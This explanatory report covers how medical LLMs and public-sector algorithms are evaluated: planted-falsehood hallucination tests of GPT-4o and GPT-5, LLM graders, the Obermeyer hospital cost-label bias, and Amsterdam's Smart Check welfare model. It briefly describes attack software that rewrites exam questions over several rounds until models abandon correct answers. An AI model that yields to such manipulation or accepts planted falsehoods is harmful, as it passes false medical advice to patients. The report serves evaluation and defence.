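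| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the false detail, no caution | 53% | 65% |
| Accepted the false detail, with caution | 23% | 7.67% |
| Share of hallucinations the caution removed | 57% | 88% |
| Mental health flags for several LGBTQIA+ labels | 41–73% | 100% |

GPT-5 showed no improvement in how much its decisions varied with the patient's identity, and it seemed worse on several measures. It rated patients from several marginalised groups as more urgent but recommended less advanced testing for them.

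The planted-falsehood results are more surprising, because which model does better depends on the prompt. If each model was tested on 300 cases, the 95% interval for the increase from GPT-4o's 53% to GPT-5's 65% runs from about 4 to 20 percentage points, so GPT-5 was very probably worse by default. With the caution, it was clearly better. A hospital that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would see its rate on this test rise by 12 points without the caution and fall by 15 points with it.

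The caution's effect on GPT-5 also couldn't have been estimated accurately from its effect on GPT-4o. It removed 57% of GPT-4o's hallucinations. If it had removed the same share of GPT-5's, 28% of cases would still have contained one, more than three times the measured rate. This estimate would have overstated the risk, but another could understate it. Old results can't replace testing the new model, but they are useful for deciding what to test and perhaps how many cases to use.

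Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, and its results don't apply to them either. Girish Nadkarni, one of the senior researchers, argues in ConsultantLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* for regular reassessment, because developers keep updating their models and performance can shift. Tests with planted falsehoods are fairly easy to repeat, because an evaluator who suspects that a developer has trained a model on the published cases can invent new diseases.

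### Why other studies found improvement

These results seem to contradict research in which newer models hallucinated less. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) compared models on Med-HALT, a benchmark for medical hallucinations. Recent models, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, typically resisted hallucination well from the start and improved moderately but consistently when made to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought). Older models, including some built for medicine, often scored low at first but could improve with step-by-step reasoning, a search tool or a better prompt. Even so, the paper reports that "non-trivial levels of hallucination persist".

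Part of the explanation is that the two teams counted different things. Kim and colleagues define a medical hallucination as any misleading medical content generated by a model. The Mount Sinai team counted only the acceptance of a falsehood that the user had supplied. Step-by-step reasoning can help a model avoid its own mistakes, but valid reasoning from a false premise will often lead to a false conclusion and make the explanation more convincing. To protect the user, the model has to question the premise, which GPT-5 mostly did not do until prompted to.

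The size of the fall, from 65% to under 8%, suggests that GPT-5 could already recognise most of the fabricated details. If so, the default rate reflects how the model treats users' claims more than its medical knowledge, and there is no reason to expect that treatment to improve as its knowledge does. But the cautionary prompt may instead make the model suspicious of everything, so a hospital should also try the prompt on vignettes with genuine but rare tests and diseases.

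Reports about GPT-5 also conflict. ICT&health's *How well does OpenAI's GPT-5 answer health questions?* states that the model "significantly reduces hallucinations". AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast on clinical readiness of ChatGPT-5* describes a study of medical images in which GPT-5 reported at least one hallucinated finding in 60% of exams, up from 46.8% for the older GPT-4V. The omission rate also rose, from 16.2% to 22.2%, although GPT-5 was better at identifying anatomy. Any comparison of hallucination rates between GPT-5 and its predecessors has to specify the task and the prompt.

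In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) took questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam that a model had answered correctly, then had attacking software alter them, for example by adding a distracting story. The most resistant model was o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, and DeepSeek-R1 also resisted longer than most. Reasoning seems to help with misleading input too, but not nearly enough, since o4-mini still changed to a wrong answer on 69% of the questions.

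### Grading by a language model

A program can tally multiple-choice answers, but someone has to read a free-text answer to judge how it treats an invented disease. At the rates Tortus paid, grading 5,400 outputs would cost about £54,000. Researchers who want to grade many more usually have another language model judge each answer against a written rule. In their audit, Pan and colleagues scored more than 100,000 small tasks, using an automated detector for hallucinations, and validated their system against clinicians.

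That validation matters because a grader makes errors of its own. Its sensitivity is the share of real hallucinations it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound answers it passes. If the true hallucination rate is p, the grader correctly flags p × sensitivity of all answers and wrongly flags (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). The observed rate is the sum of the two. Solving for p gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

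Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test.

Suppose the grader flags 5% of answers, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. The true hallucination rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77, or about 2.6%. Out of 10,000 answers, about 260 contain a hallucination, and the grader catches 208 of them. It also flags 292 of the 9,740 sound answers. Although the grader correctly passes 97% of sound answers, more than half of its flags are false alarms because sound answers far outnumber those with hallucinations.

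The correction can also raise a reported rate. If the same grader had reported GPT-5's 65%, the true rate would be about 81%, because at such a high rate the grader would miss far more hallucinations than it would falsely flag. Without correction, a grader with these error rates understates hallucination rates above about 13%, where the two kinds of error cancel out, and overstates lower ones.

At low rates, the estimated true rate depends heavily on the grader's specificity. If the specificity were 96% instead of 97%, the estimate in the example would be 1.3%, and if it were 98%, the estimate would be 3.8%. To measure the specificity to within one percentage point, doctors would have to check the grader's verdicts on about 1,100 sound answers. With an assumed specificity of 97%, an observed rate below 3% would produce a negative estimate, a sign that the assumed specificity is too low or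 that the grader is too crude for the job.

Comparing two versions of a system with the same grader avoids some of these problems. If the grader's error rates stay constant, they shrink every difference by the same factor, here 0.77, so a measured fall of 22 points would mean a true fall of about 29. But the error rates may change. A cautionary prompt makes answers more hedged, and the grader might mistake a hedge for a rejection. A new model might also make errors that are harder for the grader to detect. Doctors should therefore recheck the grader on a fresh sample whenever the system is measured again.

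Planted falsehoods make grading easier because the evaluator can tell the grader which detail is false. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) used this advantage in an orthodontics test, described in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*. Of their 100 questions, 45 deliberately named something that does not exist, so any substantive elaboration on it was unsupported.

### Whether planted errors predict real ones

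GPT-5's default rate of 65% applies only to cases that contain a planted falsehood, so it does not measure how often patients would get false advice or be harmed. To estimate how often the fault would occur in use, a hospital also needs to know how many of its records contain a false detail. If one in 50 did, and GPT-5 treated real mistakes like planted ones, it would pass on a false detail in 1.3% of its answers by default and in 0.15% with the caution. Doctors would then catch some of these.

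Real mistakes also look different from planted ones. A model can in principle detect that "serum neurostatin" does not exist. But when a scribe records the wrong drug, as 12 of Ontario's approved scribes did, the drug exists and the sentence looks normal, so the model could detect the mistake only if the drug did not fit the rest of the case. A caution that works well on invented terms may do much less against such errors.

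Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a later study there that used more realistic material. The researchers inserted one fabricated recommendation into real hospital discharge summaries, and also used health myths from Reddit and 300 invented scenarios. One altered summary advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms", and several models accepted the advice. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios* reports that models accepted the false information in 32% of the original prompts.

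That is about half the 66% in the earlier study, but the two studies used different models and falsehoods, and the average includes internet myths. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, models were especially likely to accept fabrications in authoritative clinical prose, which is how hospital records are written. A hospital would learn more from the rate for discharge summaries than from the average.

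Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service from OpenAI, on 60 vignettes under 16 conditions each. The most dangerous failures occurred in emergencies and in cases that were not urgent at all, so the overall error rate of such a service would rise or fall with the share of its users who have either kind of case.

Results from software that attacks a model are even less representative of how often models fail in everyday use. Pan and colleagues report that a median of 94% of correct answers became wrong, but their software had up to five rounds with each question and based each new attempt on the model's previous answers. If each round had an independent 43% chance of success, at least one of five rounds would succeed 94% of the time. A hospital can use this result to judge how easily a model breaks under pressure, but hardly any doctor tries five times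 in a row to mislead a chatbot.

Planted errors are more useful for comparison. In Mount Sinai's account of the discharge-summary study, Omar suggests that hospitals measure how often a model passes on a lie and whether that rate falls in the next generation. A sharp rise after an update would be a good reason to hold the update back, whatever the rate in real use. But the hospital has to run the comparison with its own prompt, because adding the caution reverses the ranking of GPT-4o and GPT-5.

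### When a changed recommendation is discrimination

If a model changes its recommendation because the prompt describes the patient as Black, the change is closer to open discrimination than to disparate impact, since the label itself affects the decision. Whether the change is wrong depends on whether the label is medically relevant.

A patient's identity is sometimes relevant to their care. Discharging a homeless patient with a drug that needs refrigeration is a mistake, so a good model should respond to the label "homeless". *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* (Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues, 2025) included some situations in which a patient's identity mattered to the care and others in which it did not. In a larger test, clinicians could decide beforehand which labels may affect which recommendations in each case, and evaluators would count only the other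 changes in recommendations.

For some LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 offered a mental health assessment in all 500 emergencies, so the medical facts had no influence on its answer. This is hard to justify by the higher rates of depression in some LGBTQIA+ groups, because a doctor who took that risk into account would still distinguish between a patient in distress and one with a broken wrist. If the hospital believed that everyone should have an assessment, it could offer one to everyone, and the difference between groups would disappear.

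The test also does not show which group receives the right care. When models recommend more scans for the rich, poorer patients may be missing a test they need, or rich patients may be exposed to unnecessary radiation and false alarms. A higher urgency rating gets a patient to a doctor sooner but may also lead to unnecessary treatment. To find out which group is treated correctly, evaluators need clinicians to decide what each case requires, independently of the label. They can then calculate error rates for each group, as in the hiring example.

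Missing information may worsen both hallucination and bias. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) describes Carnegie Mellon research in which Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini received medical questions without the images they referred to. In 18% of cases, the models fabricated a diagnosis based on assumptions about the patient's demographic group. An evaluator who tested only for hallucination, or only for bias with complete records, could have missed this problem.

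A model that ignores all identity labels can still treat groups unequally. The hospital algorithm for selecting patients for extra care used past costs as a measure of need and did not use race as an input. It would have passed the identity test, because changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed the patient's score.

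## A hospital algorithm that used cost as a measure of need

Many US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to roughly 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed that one widely used commercial product favoured white patients over sicker Black patients. They also found the cause and tested a remedy with the developer.

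Outsiders can rarely study such software because it is proprietary. Here, a large academic hospital gave the researchers the scores, the data behind them, and records of what happened to the patients afterwards. The main sample contained 43,539 white and 6,079 Black primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm turned each patient's insurance claims from one year into a risk score for the next. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile as candidates for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would benefit them.

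### Sicker patients with the same score

Two patients with the same score should be about equally sick, whatever their race. The researchers wrote this condition as

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white],

where H is a patient's actual health, R is the risk score and E is the average. They measured health mainly by counting active chronic conditions, such as diabetes and high blood pressure. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3% that chance could not plausibly explain.

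To see how this affected access to the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy, according to a summary by NIHCM, a health care research foundation. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These are shares of the patients selected, though the paper's abstract can be misread as saying that 46.5% of all Black patients would get help. That would be impossible, because 46.5% of Black patients would be more than 5% of all patients, and only 3% of patients are above the threshold.

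An auditor who looked only at selection rates would have reached the opposite conclusion, that the algorithm disadvantaged white patients. If 3% of the sample was above the threshold, the hospital selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients. The impact ratio for white patients was about 0.63, well below the four-fifths threshold. In the simulation, the gap widens to about 12% of Black patients and 2% of white patients, because Black patients in this sample were much sicker on average.

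### Why the cost predictions looked accurate

The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. It predicted cost well for both Black and white patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, actual costs the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. If the developer had compared predicted and actual costs separately by race, it would have found little wrong.

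The fault was in the link between cost and illness. The hospital's records show it in averages per patient per year:

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Cost divided by conditions | $6,283 | $4,443 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Black patients cost 12% more than white patients overall but had 58% more chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions. Average spending alone would not have suggested that Black patients received less care.

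The type of care also differed, with more of Black patients' spending going towards interventions such as emergency visits for complications of diabetes, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Nearly everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage is not the explanation. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* mentions two explanations that researchers have proposed: obstacles to getting care, and distrust of medicine after abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which doctors deliberately left Black men's syphilis untreated.

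A simplified example shows why more accurate cost predictions would not have helped. Suppose the health system spends $2,000 on each condition of a white patient and $1,500 on each condition of a Black patient. A model that predicts cost perfectly gives the same score to everyone who will cost $12,000, but the white patients with that score have six conditions and the Black patients have eight. The model has reproduced the difference in spending, and the real algorithm could do this without race as an input.

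### Changing what the model predicts

The researchers first trained three models on the hospital's data to predict total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the total cost model and 26.7% in the chronic conditions model. Both models used the same data and method, so the choice of what to predict nearly doubled the Black share. The share was still far below the 46.5% in the simulation, which used information that no real model has in advance about how sick everybody turned out to be.

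The researchers then contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data set of about 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than they would have had if they had been as healthy as white patients with the same risk scores. Together, the researchers and the developer tried a score that combined predictions of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

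This is a strong example of re-measurement. The developer, which had a commercial interest in a different answer, confirmed the fault on far more patients than the original study had, and the two sides used the same measure for the remedy as for the fault. The test was somewhat circular, though, because the new score was designed partly to predict health and was then judged on health, so improvement was to be expected. A stricter test would have used an outcome that played no part in building the score, such as later deaths. No one had set an acceptability criterion either, so a hospital can't judge from the numbers alone whether the remaining 16% of the disparity is tolerable.

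The 84% also describes scores calculated from old records, and no patient had received different care because of them. When the paper came out, the developer had not yet changed its product, though the researchers hoped a later version would include the new score. Even then, a better score would only change who was considered. Doctors decide about patients below the automatic threshold, and at this hospital their decisions had corrected only a small part of the algorithm's bias. Patients also have to accept the offer. The study did not test hospitals' assumption that the sickest patients gain most from the programme. Finding out whether the new score made Black patients healthier would have required comparing hospitals that used it with hospitals that kept the old one.

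### Testing against a flawed outcome

Statisticians call this fault "label bias" because the label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, is a distorted measure of what its users care about. It is hard to detect because developers normally test a model against the same label they trained it on, so the test has the same distortion as the model. More data, more accurate predictions and separate results for each group don't reveal it.

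Adding information to a model can make it worse even as its test results improve. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024), which reanalyses the case of the hospital algorithm, recommends leaving out a variable if, with the model's other variables held constant, it is positively related to the label but negatively related to the true outcome, or the reverse. Suppose that people who live near a specialist clinic use it more and are slightly healthier as a result. Including distance to the clinic would help a model predict cost, so the model would do better when tested against cost. But it would also give higher scores to people who live near the clinic, although they have less need.

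The count of chronic conditions isn't a perfect measure of need either. A condition enters the records only when a doctor diagnoses it, and people who see doctors less often probably have more undiagnosed illness. If that applied to Black patients here, the true gap was larger than 26.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also looked at laboratory results and vital signs, which measure the severity of illness. Black patients had higher average blood sugar and blood pressure. These measures exist only for people who were tested, but a disparity that appears in several imperfect measures is more convincing than one that appears in only one.

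A developer can examine the choice of label before building anything. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a metric based on how easily a model learns an outcome for each group. The paper reports that AEquity, applied to the three outcomes from the 2019 study in a sample of 1,024 patients, half of them Black, identified the outcome that minimised the bias. But such a tool can only compare outcomes that have been recorded, and people who know the patients still have to say what the programme is for.

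### The duty to make reasonable efforts

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health care law of 2010, prohibits discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The definition in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, including AI systems and formulas on paper.

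Under the rule, a hospital or insurer must not discriminate on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of a tool. It also has an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with input variables that measure any of these characteristics, and it must make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies. The duties to identify and mitigate have applied since May 1, 2025.

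HHS did not define "reasonable efforts" by a number or a test. In its explanation of the rule in the Federal Register (2024), it said it would judge each case on several factors:

- the organisation's size and resources;
- whether it used the tool as the developer intended or had adapted it;
- whether the developer had told it about a potential for discrimination;
- whether it had a process for evaluating its tools, such as asking developers for information or following the medical literature.

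A large hospital that customised an algorithm and ignored a published warning would thus be in a worse position than a small clinic that used an approved product as directed. Mitigation does not always require giving up the tool. According to the *ACA Section 1557 Fact Sheet*, HHS did not intend to hinder the use of such tools, which can also reduce disparities.

These duties would have been a poor way to find the fault in the hospital algorithm. A hospital that searched its tools for race variables would have found none in this one. It might still have had to examine the algorithm because the inputs included age and sex, but the rule does not require comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score. The rule also binds the organisations that use a tool, while in this case the developer controlled what the model predicted. A hospital can ask a developer for evidence, but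 the rule gives it no power to compel an answer.

### The rule after the changes of 2025 and 2026

The rule on decision support tools is still in force in late 2026. On October 22, 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, but only to the extent that they defined sex discrimination to include gender identity. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include the rule on decision support tools, and confirms that the rest of the regulation remains in force. HHS says it will continue to enforce the protections on race, age, disability and other grounds. In September 2026, HHS (2026) announced that it had found violations of section 1557 at Duke University's medical school, but these involved admissions, not software.

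A change to a related law may matter more. On July 23, 2026, HHS announced that it was ending disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people, reports that HHS removed the ban on methods of administration that have a discriminatory effect. LeadingAge describes the change as limited to Title VI, but the section 1557 regulation requires hospitals to follow the specific prohibitions in the Title VI regulations, so that part of section 1557 probably no longer bans discriminatory effects either. The section 1557 regulation also contains a general ban on discrimination, but whether that ban alone covers unintended effects is unsettled.

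The hospital algorithm's effects were unintended. Nobody has shown that its developer chose cost in order to exclude Black patients, and US courts generally treat discrimination as intentional only if someone adopts a rule because of its effect on a group, not merely despite that effect. HHS says it will consider statistical disparities, together with other evidence, when it investigates intent. A comparison like the one in the 2019 study could support a claim of intentional discrimination, but it is unlikely to be enough to decide the case.

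HHS justified the change partly by arguing that liability for effects had encouraged hospitals and others to balance numbers by race. That objection would apply to a hospital that added points to Black patients' scores or used the simulation's swapping procedure to fill real places. It applies much less to the remedy the researchers and the developer tested, because the revised score still did not use race and ranked patients by a closer measure of how sick they were.

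## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, corrected for bias and then abandoned

Smart Check was Amsterdam's model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city found bias in the first version and corrected it. It then tried the corrected model on real applicants, whereas Obermeyer and his colleagues could test their revised hospital score only on old records. A different bias appeared in Amsterdam's trial, and the city stopped the project in November 2023.

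Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. The national government, with the help of an algorithm, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. A year earlier, a court in The Hague had ruled that SyRI, another national system for detecting welfare fraud, was unlawful (*Applied and Filtered*, 2026).

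Much of the public evidence about Smart Check comes from an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city gave them its code and documentation, but European data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records. The journalists therefore wrote tests, and officials ran them on the real data and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that this arrangement required trust, and that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

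### The model and its training data

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. An investigation may also delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review story republished by the Pulitzer Center.

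The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted fewer investigations, with more of them finding errors. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much must pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

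Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features, including earlier benefit claims, assets and the number of addresses on file. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so that staff can see what raised a score. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postal codes because they can stand in for ethnicity. According to the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit.

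The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people on welfare. So the model learned mostly from people who had already aroused suspicion. The label was also a matter of judgement, as the city admitted, so, like the hospital's cost data, it was an imperfect record of what the model was supposed to find.

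### Four measures of the same model

Lighthouse's figures for the first version show how much the verdict depends on the choice of measure.

| | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
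| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated people without Dutch citizenship worse on the first three measures, but it treated Dutch citizens worse on the last, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong.

Amsterdam chose the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It regarded the false discovery rate as a measure of efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because staff only need to check the people the model flags. For the false positive rate, they would also have to find out how many of the people it doesn't flag had made no mistake.

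But equal false positive shares don't protect innocent people equally. The figures in the table imply that about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants were worth investigating. If the false positive share had been 13.7% in both groups, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants (13.7 / 40.3) and 26% for Dutch applicants.

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By false positive share, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

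The team ran the same test on its caseworkers, a comparison that few organisations make before they introduce a model. The caseworkers' errors showed the opposite bias to the first model's, falling more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. Overall, though, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers.

### Why a flag can't mean the same for everyone

In the hiring example, equal selection rates conflicted with equal error rates. Equal error rates can also conflict with making a flag equally likely to be correct in each group. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 100 applications in group A and 300 in group B contain a serious error. A model flags 80% of the faulty applications.

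| | Group A | Group B, same error rates as A | Group B, flags as reliable as A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty and flagged | 80 of 100 | 240 of 300 | 240 of 300 |
| Correct but flagged | 90 of 900 | 70 of 700 | 270 of 700 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 39% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 53% | 23% | 53% |

In the second column, an honest applicant runs the same risk in either group, but a flag in group A is wrong more than twice as often. In the third column, flags are equally reliable, but an honest person in group B is almost four times as likely to get one. The quantities are tied together by

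false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × d/(1 − d) × s,

where p is the share of faulty applications in the group, d is the false discovery rate and s is the share of faulty applications the model catches. If p differs between groups and d and s are the same, the false positive rates must differ. The exceptions are of little practical use, such as a model that never flags anyone wrongly.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a US tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, recalls that the news organisation ProPublica found the tool's false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. But COMPAS met another fairness criterion, calibration, because defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend in each group.

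A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, even though the formula rules out equality on all the measures together. Lighthouse therefore slightly overstates the conflict when it writes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. In Amsterdam, however, the correction did not narrow the gaps together.

### Correcting the training data

The team used reweighting, which makes some past cases count more than others when the model learns, so that the statistical link between group and outcome disappears from the data.

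Suppose the records cover 100 people with a Western nationality, of whom 40 were worth investigating, and 100 with a non-Western one, of whom 60 were. If nationality and outcome were unrelated, there would be 50 in each group. One common formula divides the expected number by the actual number to get the weight of each case:

| | Western nationality | Non-Western nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy | 50/40 = 1.25 | 50/60 = 0.83 |
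| Not investigation-worthy | 50/60 = 0.83 | 50/40 = 1.25 |

Both groups now count as 50 of each kind. A feature that is merely more common among non-Western applicants no longer helps predict the outcome, so the model is less likely to rely on it. Amsterdam shifted its weights in the same directions. The method uses nationality only during training, so the finished model can score an applicant without it.

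On past data, the correction made the false positive shares for Western and non-Western nationalities almost equal, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children also grew substantially, which the city missed because it had not tested for parenthood. The city had also not tried to correct the bias against men.

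Other researchers have had mixed results with such corrections. Achterhold and colleagues studied a model for profiling jobseekers and found that most corrections made it fairer without making it less accurate. Goedhart, who completed a study at the City of Amsterdam in October 2020, was more cautious. In *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, published by the Dutch statistics office (CBS), Goedhart concludes that fairness formulas "don't always deliver on their promises" and that much depends on the quality of the original data.

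### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others, reversing both of the first version's biases. Lighthouse found that it also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often than those without.

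The model also failed to achieve its main purpose. Lighthouse reports that it mostly led to more investigations, which were hardly more likely to find a problem than those started by caseworkers. The city, however, reports on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Part of the disagreement may come from whether errors are measured as a share of flags or as a number of people. If more people are flagged, the number wrongly flagged can rise even when the share of wrong flags falls slightly.

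The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel. According to Lighthouse, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the model's bias with theirs. Randomly assigning half of the applications to caseworkers would have given the city a fair comparison.

### Why the correction did not last

A pilot of 1,600 applications is small for measuring bias. Suppose half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men (10%) and 98 of 800 women (12.25%). Women would be wrongly flagged about 22% more often, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.93 to 1.62, so chance could explain the difference. If the model had wrongly flagged twice as many people in each group, the same ratio would be barely enough to rule out chance. The uncertainty is greater for smaller groups, such as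 people with a particular nationality. "Inconclusive" may therefore be a fair description, even though the measured differences were worrying.

The applicants had also changed. The recent applications in the first test dated from the pandemic, and the training data came from people already selected for investigation. Lighthouse attributes the excess flags to this selection. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, so the 0.56 threshold was probably too low for ordinary applicants, and raising it would have reduced the flags.

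A change in the population can also upset the balance between groups. Suppose that among people already under investigation, 50% of group A and 40% of group B had made no mistake, and that the model wrongly flags 30% of these people in group A and 37.5% in group B. The false positive share is then 15% in both groups. If the city applies the same model to all applicants, and 90% of each group have made no mistake, the share rises to 27% in group A and 34% in group B. With other numbers, group A could have had the larger share.

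The labels are another weakness. Caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often, which suggests that they may have sent Dutch applicants for investigation on weaker grounds. The records would then contain many Dutch people found to have done nothing wrong, and a model trained on these records would associate features common among Dutch applicants with lower risk. The caseworkers' bias against Dutch nationals could therefore make the model biased against everyone else. This is only a possible explanation for the first version's results, and the cause of the later reversal is even less clear. But reweighting could not have corrected such labels, because it only changes how much each judgement counts.

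Better labels would have required investigating a random sample of applicants, most of whom would have done nothing to deserve it. A less intrusive option before the pilot was to run the corrected model on new applications, as the city had done with the first version, with experts checking the flags and no consequences for anyone. That might well have revealed the reversal. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that discrimination can really be determined only after it has occurred. A test without consequences comes close to an exception, because it can show whom the model would wrongly flag before anyone is investigated.

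### The decision to stop

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project. The city council agreed the following April. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias.

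The city's stated reason was that it could not rule out unintended discrimination "with certainty". Taken literally, that is a standard no evaluation can meet, and the caseworkers would have failed it too. A numerical limit would have been more useful, such as requiring evidence that no group was wrongly flagged more than 1.25 times as often as another. If the groups were equally large and 10% of each were wrongly flagged, the city would have needed about 2,800 applications to show this. It could have worked this out before the pilot, then either planned a longer one or decided that the test wasn't worth the burden on applicants.

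Even so, there is a good case that the evaluation worked. The city spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte. It stopped after a few months, whereas the childcare benefits scandal went on for six years. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to check whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

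Stopping the model did not make the system fair, because applications went back to the caseworkers whose errors had disproportionately affected women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Council members have also asked how officials prevent bias when handling applications, according to a letter from the City of Amsterdam.

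### Objections that no bias test could answer

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, had opposed the model before the city had any results. It heard about the plan in late 2021 and called for an end to the project in March 2022. It objected to treating age as a sign of risk, to the lack of democratic control, and to processing so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

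The city responded by removing age and other variables and taking more care to show that it used personal data responsibly, but it went ahead with the model. It argued that better screening would spare honest people an investigation. De Koning doubted that any version would have satisfied the council. He thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system and afraid of another scandal. The 3% figure does understate what the model was meant to detect, which included mistakes as well as fraud. Still, the council's main objection was that the city should not profile people who depend on welfare in this way at all, and removing variables did not address that.

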